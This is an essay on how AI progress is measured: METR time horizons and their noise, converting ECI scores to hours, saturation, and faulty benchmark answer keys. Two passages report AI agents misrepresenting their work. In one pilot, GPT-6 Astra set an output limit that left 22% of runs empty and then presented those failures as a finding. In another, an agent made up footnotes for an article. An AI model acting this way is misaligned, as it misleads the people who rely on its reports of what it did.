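The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor for timed tasks from about 3 to about 1.6. Expert estimates don't benefit from this averaging, and they are most common among the longest tasks, where precision matters most. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times. If later baselines kept the original eight-hour limit, that would explain much of the shortage.

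Random errors of this kind tend to inflate time horizons that are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose length researchers overestimated, the same selection effect that inflates the best of several Arena scores. A model that passes a 12-hour task mislabelled as 24 hours then seems more capable than it is.

METR can't remove the noise, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more, using a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It created 200 noisier versions of the data at each of several noise levels, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated that relationship back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the fitted relationship implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain would raise the horizon by 57%. Dividing the original estimate by 1.57 gives a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38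 minutes, which is 36% lower.

The extrapolation is fragile, because the same amount of added noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Encouragingly, the correction brings the estimates from different curves closer together, and four of the curves give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Combining the correction with the private tasks gives about 5 hours 20 minutes on the standard curve, which is less than half the headline figure and at the bottom of the published interval.

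A separate dispute concerns how to estimate a task's length from human attempts. METR uses only successful attempts. If someone works on a task for six hours and fails, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with failed attempts included and got horizons 28–47% longer. METR accepts that including failures would increase its estimates of task length, but it left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

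Time horizons also depend on whose task times are used and how they are averaged. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would add about 25% to the average human time. Timing top engineers, such as those at AI companies, or people who already know the project would shorten the horizons, because both groups would be faster than METR's contractors. The contractors start with no background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. It says its times probably overstate how long the same work takes a professional in their own job.

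A constant error doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic chart, so these errors affect a trend only if they vary with task length. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

This reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend. In METR's January list, Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the list's author, raises a similar concern about the long tasks without baselines. If the estimated lengths of those tasks are systematically wrong, METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

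Suppose that recorded task times are correct up to 2 hours but increasingly too long beyond that, so that a task recorded as 16 hours really takes 8. The rise from one minute to 16 hours would look like 10 doublings when it is really 9, an error of about a tenth. The rise from 2 hours to 16 would look like 3 doublings when it is really 2, so an analyst looking only at models in that range would overstate the rate of progress by half. METR's defence of the long-run slope therefore still holds, but this kind of error matters much more for claims about the last year or two.

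The longer tasks in the November update should constrain the curve better above 16 hours. They may also reduce the noise, depending on how many of their lengths come from timing people doing them, which becomes harder to arrange as tasks approach a week.

### Other kinds of work

METR measures its horizons on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a follow-up study, METR applied the method to other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At one doubling every seven months, that gap amounts to a lag of three to four years. The January list puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world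 at only about 2 minutes.

Even within software, METR found that models performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. The November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than humans did, Newsroom America reports.

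Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison doesn't test METR's measurements directly, because the projections convert ECI scores into METR's units, which adds error. Still, ratios of this size are in line with the differences METR found between domains, and they are a good reason not to read a software horizon as a forecast for whole jobs.

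In some domains the method doesn't work, because human time hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found a low correlation between the two for questions about videos. OpenAI saw no relation between success and price on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. A curve fitted to such tasks would be nearly flat, so the point where it crosses 50% would mean very little.

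### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

On METR's own suite, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models well overall. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models, using a flexible curve shared by all the models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was almost constant between 2 and 30 minutes.

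The standard logistic curve does not flatten along this stretch, so it misestimates the horizons of models that fall there. The new estimates differ most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures, and most of the improvement came from these models.

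Once a model can do 2-minute tasks reliably, a small improvement lets it do most 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimate each model's ability directly, as in IRT, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost match METR's published horizons, and are closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons are. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its task suite even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. The nearly linear relationship between ability and the logarithm of human time is a property of these 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should hold for longer tasks.

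## Does the unit of measurement decide whether progress looks linear or exponential?

Two of the best-known charts of AI progress have very different shapes. On Epoch's chart, the ECI of the best models rises in a nearly straight line. On METR's chart, when hours are plotted on a linear scale, the time horizon stays near zero for years and then rises steeply. A simple formula converts one measure into the other, yet people cite the ECI as evidence of steady improvement and time horizons as evidence of explosive growth.

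### One series, several shapes

A monotone transformation can change the shape of a trend without changing the order of the models. The table shows three such transformations of capability in the five-model example: its square root, the 50% horizon in minutes (4 to the power of capability), and Bradley–Terry strength, scaled so that Model A's is 1.

| Year | Model | Square root of capability | Capability | Horizon in minutes | Strength |
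|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1.00 | 1 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | C | 1.41 | 2 | 16 | 55 |
| 3 | D | 1.73 | 3 | 64 | 403 |
| 4 | E | 2.00 | 4 | 256 | 2,981 |

Yearly gains in the square root shrink from 1 to 0.27, gains in capability stay at 1, and gains in minutes quadruple every year, from 3 to 192. An analyst could therefore report a slowdown, steady progress or exponential growth from the same five models. The ambiguity exists even within a single method. Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths give identical predictions about who wins, but the five models' ratings form a straight line while their strengths multiply by 7.4 a year.

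A change of unit can make any series that always rises look straight, accelerating or flattening. For example, replacing each record-setting model's score with its release date, counted in years from the start of the series, keeps the models in the same order and makes the plot of scores against time a straight line. Squaring the new scores makes the line accelerate, and taking their square root makes it flatten. The shape of a curve is therefore evidence about the pace of progress only if there is a good reason to prefer its unit.

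Changing the unit can create or remove a gradual curve more easily than a sudden break. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year until Model C and by two units a year afterwards. In minutes, the slope at Model C still doubles, from 22 a year to 44. It would double under any smooth transformation, because over a short enough stretch such a transformation multiplies all gaps by the same number. Only a scale with its own kink at that level of capability could produce a false break, so critics of the apparent acceleration in 2024 look for a point where one set of tests takes over from another. But measuring the true ratio requires many models released close to the break. With one model a year, the yearly gain in minutes would rise twentyfold, from 12 to 240.

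### Converting the ECI into hours

Ho and colleagues matched their capability estimates to METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and kept the rest for validation. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on their WinoGrande-based scale. The formula has an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The same exercise with GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

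The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so it doubles every 0.19 units, or about 4.3 ECI points. Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 points per doubling when it launched the index.

The conversion also turns the frontier's rate of progress into a doubling time. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and 0.55 × 3.69 is 2.03, so the horizon grew by a factor of e^2.03, or 7.6, each year. It therefore doubled every 12 × ln 2 / 2.03 = 4.1 months. The paper does this calculation in a footnote and gets about 4 months, but its main text gives about 5. A doubling time of 5 months corresponds to a rise of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the paper's 95% confidence interval. The top, 0.67 units, gives 3.4 months.

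More recent ECI data show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without extended reasoning have advanced by 6. At 5 points per doubling, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months for the frontier and every 10 months for the other models. For the frontier, a straight line on the ECI chart therefore corresponds to a sevenfold increase each year in the horizon measured in hours.

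GPT-6 Astra is a rough test of whether the relationship still holds. Its ECI of 169 in November 2026 implies a horizon of about 45 hours if the horizon doubles every 5 ECI points, and about 70 hours if it doubles every 4.3. According to news reports of METR's November update, such models can finish tasks about a work week long. The 2025 formula has therefore extrapolated reasonably well, although this is only one model and Epoch has since refitted the index.

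A strong correlation between two scales does not show that either has the right spacing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order on the same index. Rank is a bad measure of progress, since a developer could make it rise a hundred times faster by splitting one large upgrade into a hundred small ones. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, which is lower than the correlation between ECI scores and rank.

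### The case against equal steps

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes a benchmark as a warped projection of whatever capability people care about. Designers' choices of tasks and weights stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. FrontierMath, for example, had 300 problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points meant 60 more solutions. A model with that gain might have become much better at mathematics in general, or it might have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. An analyst can't tell which from the score alone and has to look at the problems themselves.

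Combining many benchmarks may not cancel these distortions, because benchmark designers share habits and incentives. For instance, if designers write tests to separate the current leading models, a combined index will contain too many tasks near those models' level. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may count as only about three independent pieces of evidence.

Lewis challenges the statistical model behind the ECI. The argument's first premise is that the link function, rather than the scores, determines the distances between AI models. Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic with another common S-shaped curve on every benchmark would probably leave the broad trend intact.

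Lewis then considers the stronger assumption that all benchmarks share one curve and differ only in its position and steepness. If progress were slowing down but each new benchmark responded to smaller differences in capability than the one before, models would pass through the new tests as quickly as the old ones. An IRT fit can distinguish this from steady progress because it estimates every benchmark's slope, but only if the curves have the same shape. A rise from 50% to 73% must take as much extra capability as one from 88% to 95%, whether the test contains chess puzzles, science questions or programming tasks. Lewis sees no reason to expect this, and the data are too noisy near 0% and 100% to show whether it is true.

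Without a shared curve, only the order of the models remains. Mokken scaling, a method that assumes merely that scores never fall as ability rises, gives this kind of result. The five-model example shows why. Suppose an analyst uses minutes as the scale of capability and replaces the logistic formula with

score = 1 / (1 + (d / h)^1.44)

where h is the model's horizon and d is 4 minutes for the easy benchmark and 64 for the hard one. This reproduces all ten of the original scores exactly. The scores are therefore as consistent with capability that quadruples every year as with capability that rises by one unit.

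IRT can estimate distances between models and questions because models near a question's difficulty sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The psychologist Joel Michell, a long-standing critic of mental measurement, has pointed out that if every question had a sharp threshold, so that all models below it failed and all models above it passed, the results would show only the order of models and questions. It seems suspicious that a sharper test would make the distances impossible to estimate. Lewis partly defends the method by suggesting that a gradual curve may provide more information than a pass or a fail, as long as the inconsistency reflects the model's ability and not random error.

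Even a perfect scale of test success might not be a scale of capability. If all questions had the same slope, the Rasch model would give an interval scale, on which one extra unit always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. On that scale, improving from 1% to 50% and improving from 99% to 99.99% are equal steps of 4.6 units. For a system that searches for scientific breakthroughs, the improvement from 1% to 50% would be worth far more. An autopilot is useless at 50% and still dangerous at 99%, so nearly all of its value comes from the improvement from 99% to 99.99%. We can't use statistics to decide which step is the larger gain in capability.

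Education researchers ran into the same problem decades ago. Vertical scaling links the tests for successive school years so that a child's growth can be measured on one scale. Lewis calls it the closest human parallel to the ECI, and its results depend heavily on the method. Louis Thurstone's older method tended to show pupils' abilities spreading out in later school years, whereas some early IRT scales showed them bunching together. In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang studied the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children in the first years of school. They found that plausible ways of rescaling the scores, all of which preserved their order, reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in another.

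The ECI also has much sparser data than school tests, which may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

### Is twice the horizon twice the capability?

METR's data show roughly linear progress when measured by the share of tasks each model completes, but exponential growth when measured by the model's 50% horizon in hours. Lewis plotted the share of tasks completed against the logarithm of the horizon and found a nearly linear relationship, with each doubling of the horizon adding about 6 percentage points to the share.

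The 6-point figure comes from the make-up of the task suite, whose task lengths span 16 or 17 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spaced across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6% of them within reach. If they were instead evenly spaced by the hour, the same models would produce a very different curve of raw scores. The horizon would change much less because the fit accounts for each task's length, which is an advantage of horizons over percentages.

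Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes more from how the time people need varies with difficulty than from how AI improves. In studies, human response times vary roughly on a logarithmic scale, and differences in ability act as multipliers. On this view, the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for that person. An adult can recall a times table in a second but might need weeks of study to answer a question from a doctoral mathematics exam. If time is exponential in difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing horizon.

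Treating hours as units of capability also has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. That 426-minute increase exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so an upgrade that took two and a half months would count as a greater advance than all earlier AI research combined. In minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but on Ho and colleagues' scale it is no more than about twice as large.

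This objection is weaker than it looks, because anything that doubles regularly gains more in its latest doubling than in its whole previous history. A company whose revenue doubles every year earns more this year than in all earlier years combined, but dollars are still a suitable unit for its revenue. The objection shows only that hours don't match the everyday idea of capability, and Lewis acknowledges that the everyday idea may be wrong, since people also perceive brightness and loudness roughly logarithmically.

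The best argument for measuring progress in hours is that hours mean something without any theory of capability. Lizka, who distrusts most benchmark scales, is more comfortable with measures of real quantities, such as time horizons, agents' profits and the time people save by using AI. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a doubling of the horizon means something in practice. But the meaning is less direct than it seems, because METR's own human testers have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half by the same method. Taken literally, the scale would make Opus 4.6 eight times as capable as the professionals whose times define it.

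Epoch claims less for the ECI than its critics sometimes suggest. It says in its FAQ that equal gains should in theory be equally "impressive", but that other things people care about, such as METR's time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. The ECI can therefore rise linearly while something else grows exponentially. Impressiveness is hard to test independently. Users' reactions are one possible test, but they didn't match the estimated size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

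Some transformations are also more reasonable than others. Lewis points out that people can often compare the sizes of gaps as well as rank things. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is much larger than the one between the United States and Iceland, even though democracy has no natural unit. By the same kind of judgement, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. Temperature once had similar problems. Mercury and alcohol don't expand perfectly evenly as they warm, and their unevenness differs, so thermometers filled with them give slightly different scales. Physicists eventually resolved the disagreement by improving their theories and thermometers together. AI has no comparable theory yet, and its measures produce curves that differ in basic shape, not just by small corrections.

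### What survives a change of unit

No monotone transformation of a measure changes the order of models on it, the date on which one model overtakes another, or the lag between developers. If a second developer in the five-model example matches Model C in year 3.5 and Model D in year 4.5, those dates are the same on every transformed scale.

| Measure of the gap | Year 3.5 | Year 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
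| Square root of capability | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Horizon | 48 minutes | 192 minutes |
| Lag behind the frontier | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

Whether the second developer is catching up, keeping pace or falling far behind depends on the unit. In calendar time, it is 18 months behind on every scale. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart compare cybersecurity capabilities this way, and the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

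Lags between developers become misleading when a benchmark saturates, because followers appear to catch up when the leader has no room left to improve. A constant lag also can't show whether the frontier is speeding up, since the leader and followers could be accelerating together.

Changing the unit of measurement doesn't change how models rank, but changing the tasks can. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Lizka found a similar reversal within FrontierMath, where one of two Gemini 3 models solved more of the standard problems and the other solved more of the hardest ones.

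### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier dispute about units concerned how performance changes with model size rather than over time. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules often caused the abruptness.

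Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while accuracy on whole answers rises more than eightfold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing suitable metrics.

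Later work has only partly answered this. Wei argued that exact match is often the right measure, because an almost correct answer to an arithmetic problem is still wrong. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. They found the same pattern with continuous metrics, which suggests that some jumps are more than an effect of scoring. A smooth curve isn't necessarily more truthful either, since gradual improvement per token and a sudden rise in usable answers can both accurately describe the same model.

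### Checking the scales against people and work

Placing people on an abstract scale is one way to give it meaning. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses published human scores on the same benchmarks to add groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were models. The last column below applies the conversion to hours.

| Group | Estimated capability | Implied time horizon |
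|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 5 seconds |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 3 minutes |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2 hours |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 10 hours |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 3,100 hours |

The horizons are approximate, because the lab's fit puts GPT-5 at 2.81 instead of 2.65, which would change them by a factor of about 1.8. But a correction of that size would not fix the 5-second horizon for average humans, who can obviously do longer tasks. The conversion describes how the two measures are related in AI models, and it fails when applied to people.

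The human estimates are fragile. Most groups have only two to four scores, and the skilled generalists' score on MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from a single doctoral student. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. Including them ranks average humans above domain experts, because the scale measures difficulty for AI models, which have historically done poorly on common sense. The lab's date for when frontier models passed domain experts, 2025, depends on leaving out those eight benchmarks, though not on the unit of measurement.

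Productivity studies avoid the problem by measuring what happens when people use AI. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Lewis summarises METR's later results as a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. One caveat is that many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

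Over roughly the same period, the frontier's time horizon rose from about one hour to five, while the productivity effect went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%. The productivity series has no doubling time because it starts below zero, and two points from such different samples can't establish a shape. Lewis also notes that coding agents seem to have transformed software engineering around the time of Opus 4.5 without any visible bend in the horizon trend. Economic data don't show a single shape either. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to detect.

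For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from the work of Epoch's staff: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article and publishing an article on two sites. The agents failed all three, although GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval by then. The website worked, but many of its predictions were wrong, and in the publishing task the agent made up the article's footnotes.

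A larger test followed in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave six models 11 tasks and marked the results against the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

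In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two at the top of the ECI. None met Epoch's standard for employees. An employer therefore can't tell from a record ECI score alone whether a model can take over a job. The rise in the ECI may still reflect real improvement, since a model can improve a great deal without meeting a fixed standard.

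The unit also affects how progress looks here. The October leaders met about two-thirds of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their submissions, so their number of acceptable tasks was zero. If scores on every task rose from 65% by 5 points a quarter, that number would stay at zero for a year and a half and then jump to the maximum in the following quarter. Real tasks are unlikely to all become acceptable at the same time. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

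## When does saturation make steady progress look like a plateau?

A benchmark score can flatten because models have stopped improving, or because they already correctly answer nearly every question that can be answered. Both cases look the same on a chart of scores over time. Telling them apart usually takes a harder test and an estimate of how much scores on the old test still rise as models become more capable.

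### How much a ceiling hides

On a logistic curve, the response depends on the current score. For a benchmark with slope α and a model that scores p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1,

change in score per unit of capability = α × p × (1 − p)

| Score | p(1 − p) | Effect of a small capability gain, relative to 50% | Questions needed for equal precision, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
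| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 98% or 2% | 0.0196 | 0.08 | 13 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 25 |

A small gain in capability raises a benchmark score about one thirteenth as much at 98% as at 50%. An improvement that adds 5 points in the middle of the range adds 0.4 points at 98%.

Random noise in scores also shrinks near 0% and 100%, which partly offsets the loss of sensitivity there. With n independent questions, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing that by the slope, αp(1 − p), gives the standard error of the estimated capability, 1/(α√(n × p(1 − p))). A test therefore needs about 13 times as many questions to measure a model at 98% as precisely as one at 50%.

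### Faulty questions and lucky guesses

Many benchmarks top out below 100% because some of their answer keys are wrong, and start above 0% because models can guess. If g is the guessing rate and m the highest attainable score, then

expected score = g + (m − g) × σ(α(C − D))

Epoch AI's correction for guessing recovers the logistic part:

corrected score = (score − g) / (m − g)

Skipping this correction distorts IRT estimates as well as raw scores. Suppose 10% of the questions on the easy benchmark in the five-model example have wrong answer keys, so no model can score above 90%. Suppose also that the hard benchmark offers four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%. An analyst who knows each benchmark's difficulty and slope but ignores this ceiling and floor would infer the following capabilities.

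| Model | True capability | Estimate from the easy benchmark, with a 90% ceiling | Estimate from the hard benchmark, with a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.06 | 2.46 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 | 2.49 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| D | 3 | 2.01 | 3.26 |
| E | 4 | 2.09 | 4.16 |

Ignoring the ceiling makes steady progress look like a plateau, with yearly gains falling from almost 1 unit to less than 0.1. Ignoring the floor makes progress seem to accelerate, with yearly gains growing from 0.03 units to 0.9.

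The guessing rate usually follows from the number of answer choices, but someone has to estimate the ceiling. With no guessing, a score of 88% rescales to 98% if the ceiling is 90%, and to 93% if it is 95%. On the easy benchmark, that difference equals more than seven months of progress.

A large share of a benchmark's questions can be faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

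Before the audit, these errors may have looked like a limit on what models could do. Epoch AI had pooled 32 runs of GPT-5, which together solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other run had solved. It concluded that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. In the first three tiers, 128 of the 300 problems later turned out to be faulty. If models could solve none of those as written, the highest attainable score was about 57%, and errors in the answer key caused part of the apparent limit.

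FrontierMath is one of many benchmarks with flaws. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. These 40 were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the quality problems may not be the cause of the saturation.

### Tests that are still too hard

Scores near zero make a benchmark's difficulty almost impossible to estimate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) collected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, a score of 3%.

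A score of 3% corresponds to log-odds of −3.5, so the benchmark's difficulty is 3.5/α above the model's capability, where α is the benchmark's slope. That is 17 ECI points above Astra with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, and 44 points with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML's. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best models would reach 50% in 14 months with the steeper slope and in just over three years with the shallower one, and two solved problems aren't enough to tell which slope is right.

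Ho and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of such tests is overestimated, and faulty questions can add to the error. If 38% of a test's problems have wrong keys, a model that can solve half of the problems with correct keys scores only 31%, so the test looks harder than it is. In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the most challenging benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, were still substantially beyond the best models, but Tier 4 remained so for less than another year.

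### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the research-level part of FrontierMath, with problems that can take a specialist days. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

| Date | Model | Score | Private problems in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 48 |
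| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 41 |

The Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro figures are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the GPT-5 Pro figure is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the March score, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last score, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, or 97.6%. The leading score in this series rose from just above 10% to above 90% in about eleven months.

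The June correction also came between the 38% and 98% scores. Of the 50 original problems, including the public ones, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If models could solve none of these 19 as written, the highest possible score before the correction was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would be equivalent to 61% on the corrected benchmark. The rise to Astra would then be 37 points instead of 60, which is still very fast but slower than a chart of the published scores suggests.

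Leaked answers could also explain such a rise, but they don't seem to have inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score on FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions, yet the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withholds.

Astra's successors can improve on its Tier 4 score by only one problem, and Astra scores near zero on the Erdős problems, so neither test would show a modest improvement clearly.

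### Does better design slow saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both cases, the differences among the leading models are too small to distinguish from noise, but a benchmark is saturated only if those models are also close to its highest attainable score. Stagnation at a low score can end when a new kind of model appears.

The saturation index depends on both how close the top models' scores are and how many questions the test has. It equals e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the expected noise in that gap, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%, the index is 0.79 (high saturation) with 1,000 questions and 0.48 (moderate saturation) with 10,000. The finding that larger tests are less saturated is therefore partly a result of the formula.

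When the researchers changed how strongly the number of questions affects the noise, roughly four fifths of the benchmarks moved to a different saturation category, although their order stayed much the same. The count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks is therefore less reliable than the ranking.

Neither keeping the test questions private nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made a detectable difference to saturation, though the evidence on privacy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks that experts had curated were less saturated than others of similar age. Tier 4 still became saturated, even though it is private and written by experts.

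The study compares benchmarks of different ages at one time, so it doesn't directly measure how long any of them took to saturate. Following the same benchmarks over several years would measure that better.

### What it takes to measure past a ceiling

No method can recover differences that the scores don't contain. IRT needs models that link the saturated test to a harder one. In September 2026, when Tier 4 was nearly exhausted, the ECI still put GPT-6 Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. This gap may be within the uncertainty, but the scale could still place models above both. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with shallow curves take longer to saturate but are less precise.

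To keep showing progress as models improve, Elo-style ratings need prompts hard enough for answers to differ in quality, and judges who can tell the difference. Time horizons need longer tasks, which METR's suite lacked for much of 2026. An average needs new benchmarks, but adding them breaks the continuity of the series.

### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that AI progress was slowing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Saturated public benchmarks probably don't explain these reports, because the reports drew on people in the industry who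 knew about the work.

The ECI partly supports these reports. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which scores 137.6 in Epoch AI's data, 11 points above GPT-4, released almost two years earlier. But o1, a reasoning model released two months before GPT-4.5, scores 142.7. The reports were therefore a reasonable description of pre-training, but misleading as a forecast of progress at the frontier.

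On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored about 1 unit higher than GPT-4, a larger gain than the 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Yet talk of a plateau returned when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Cal Newport (2025) asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

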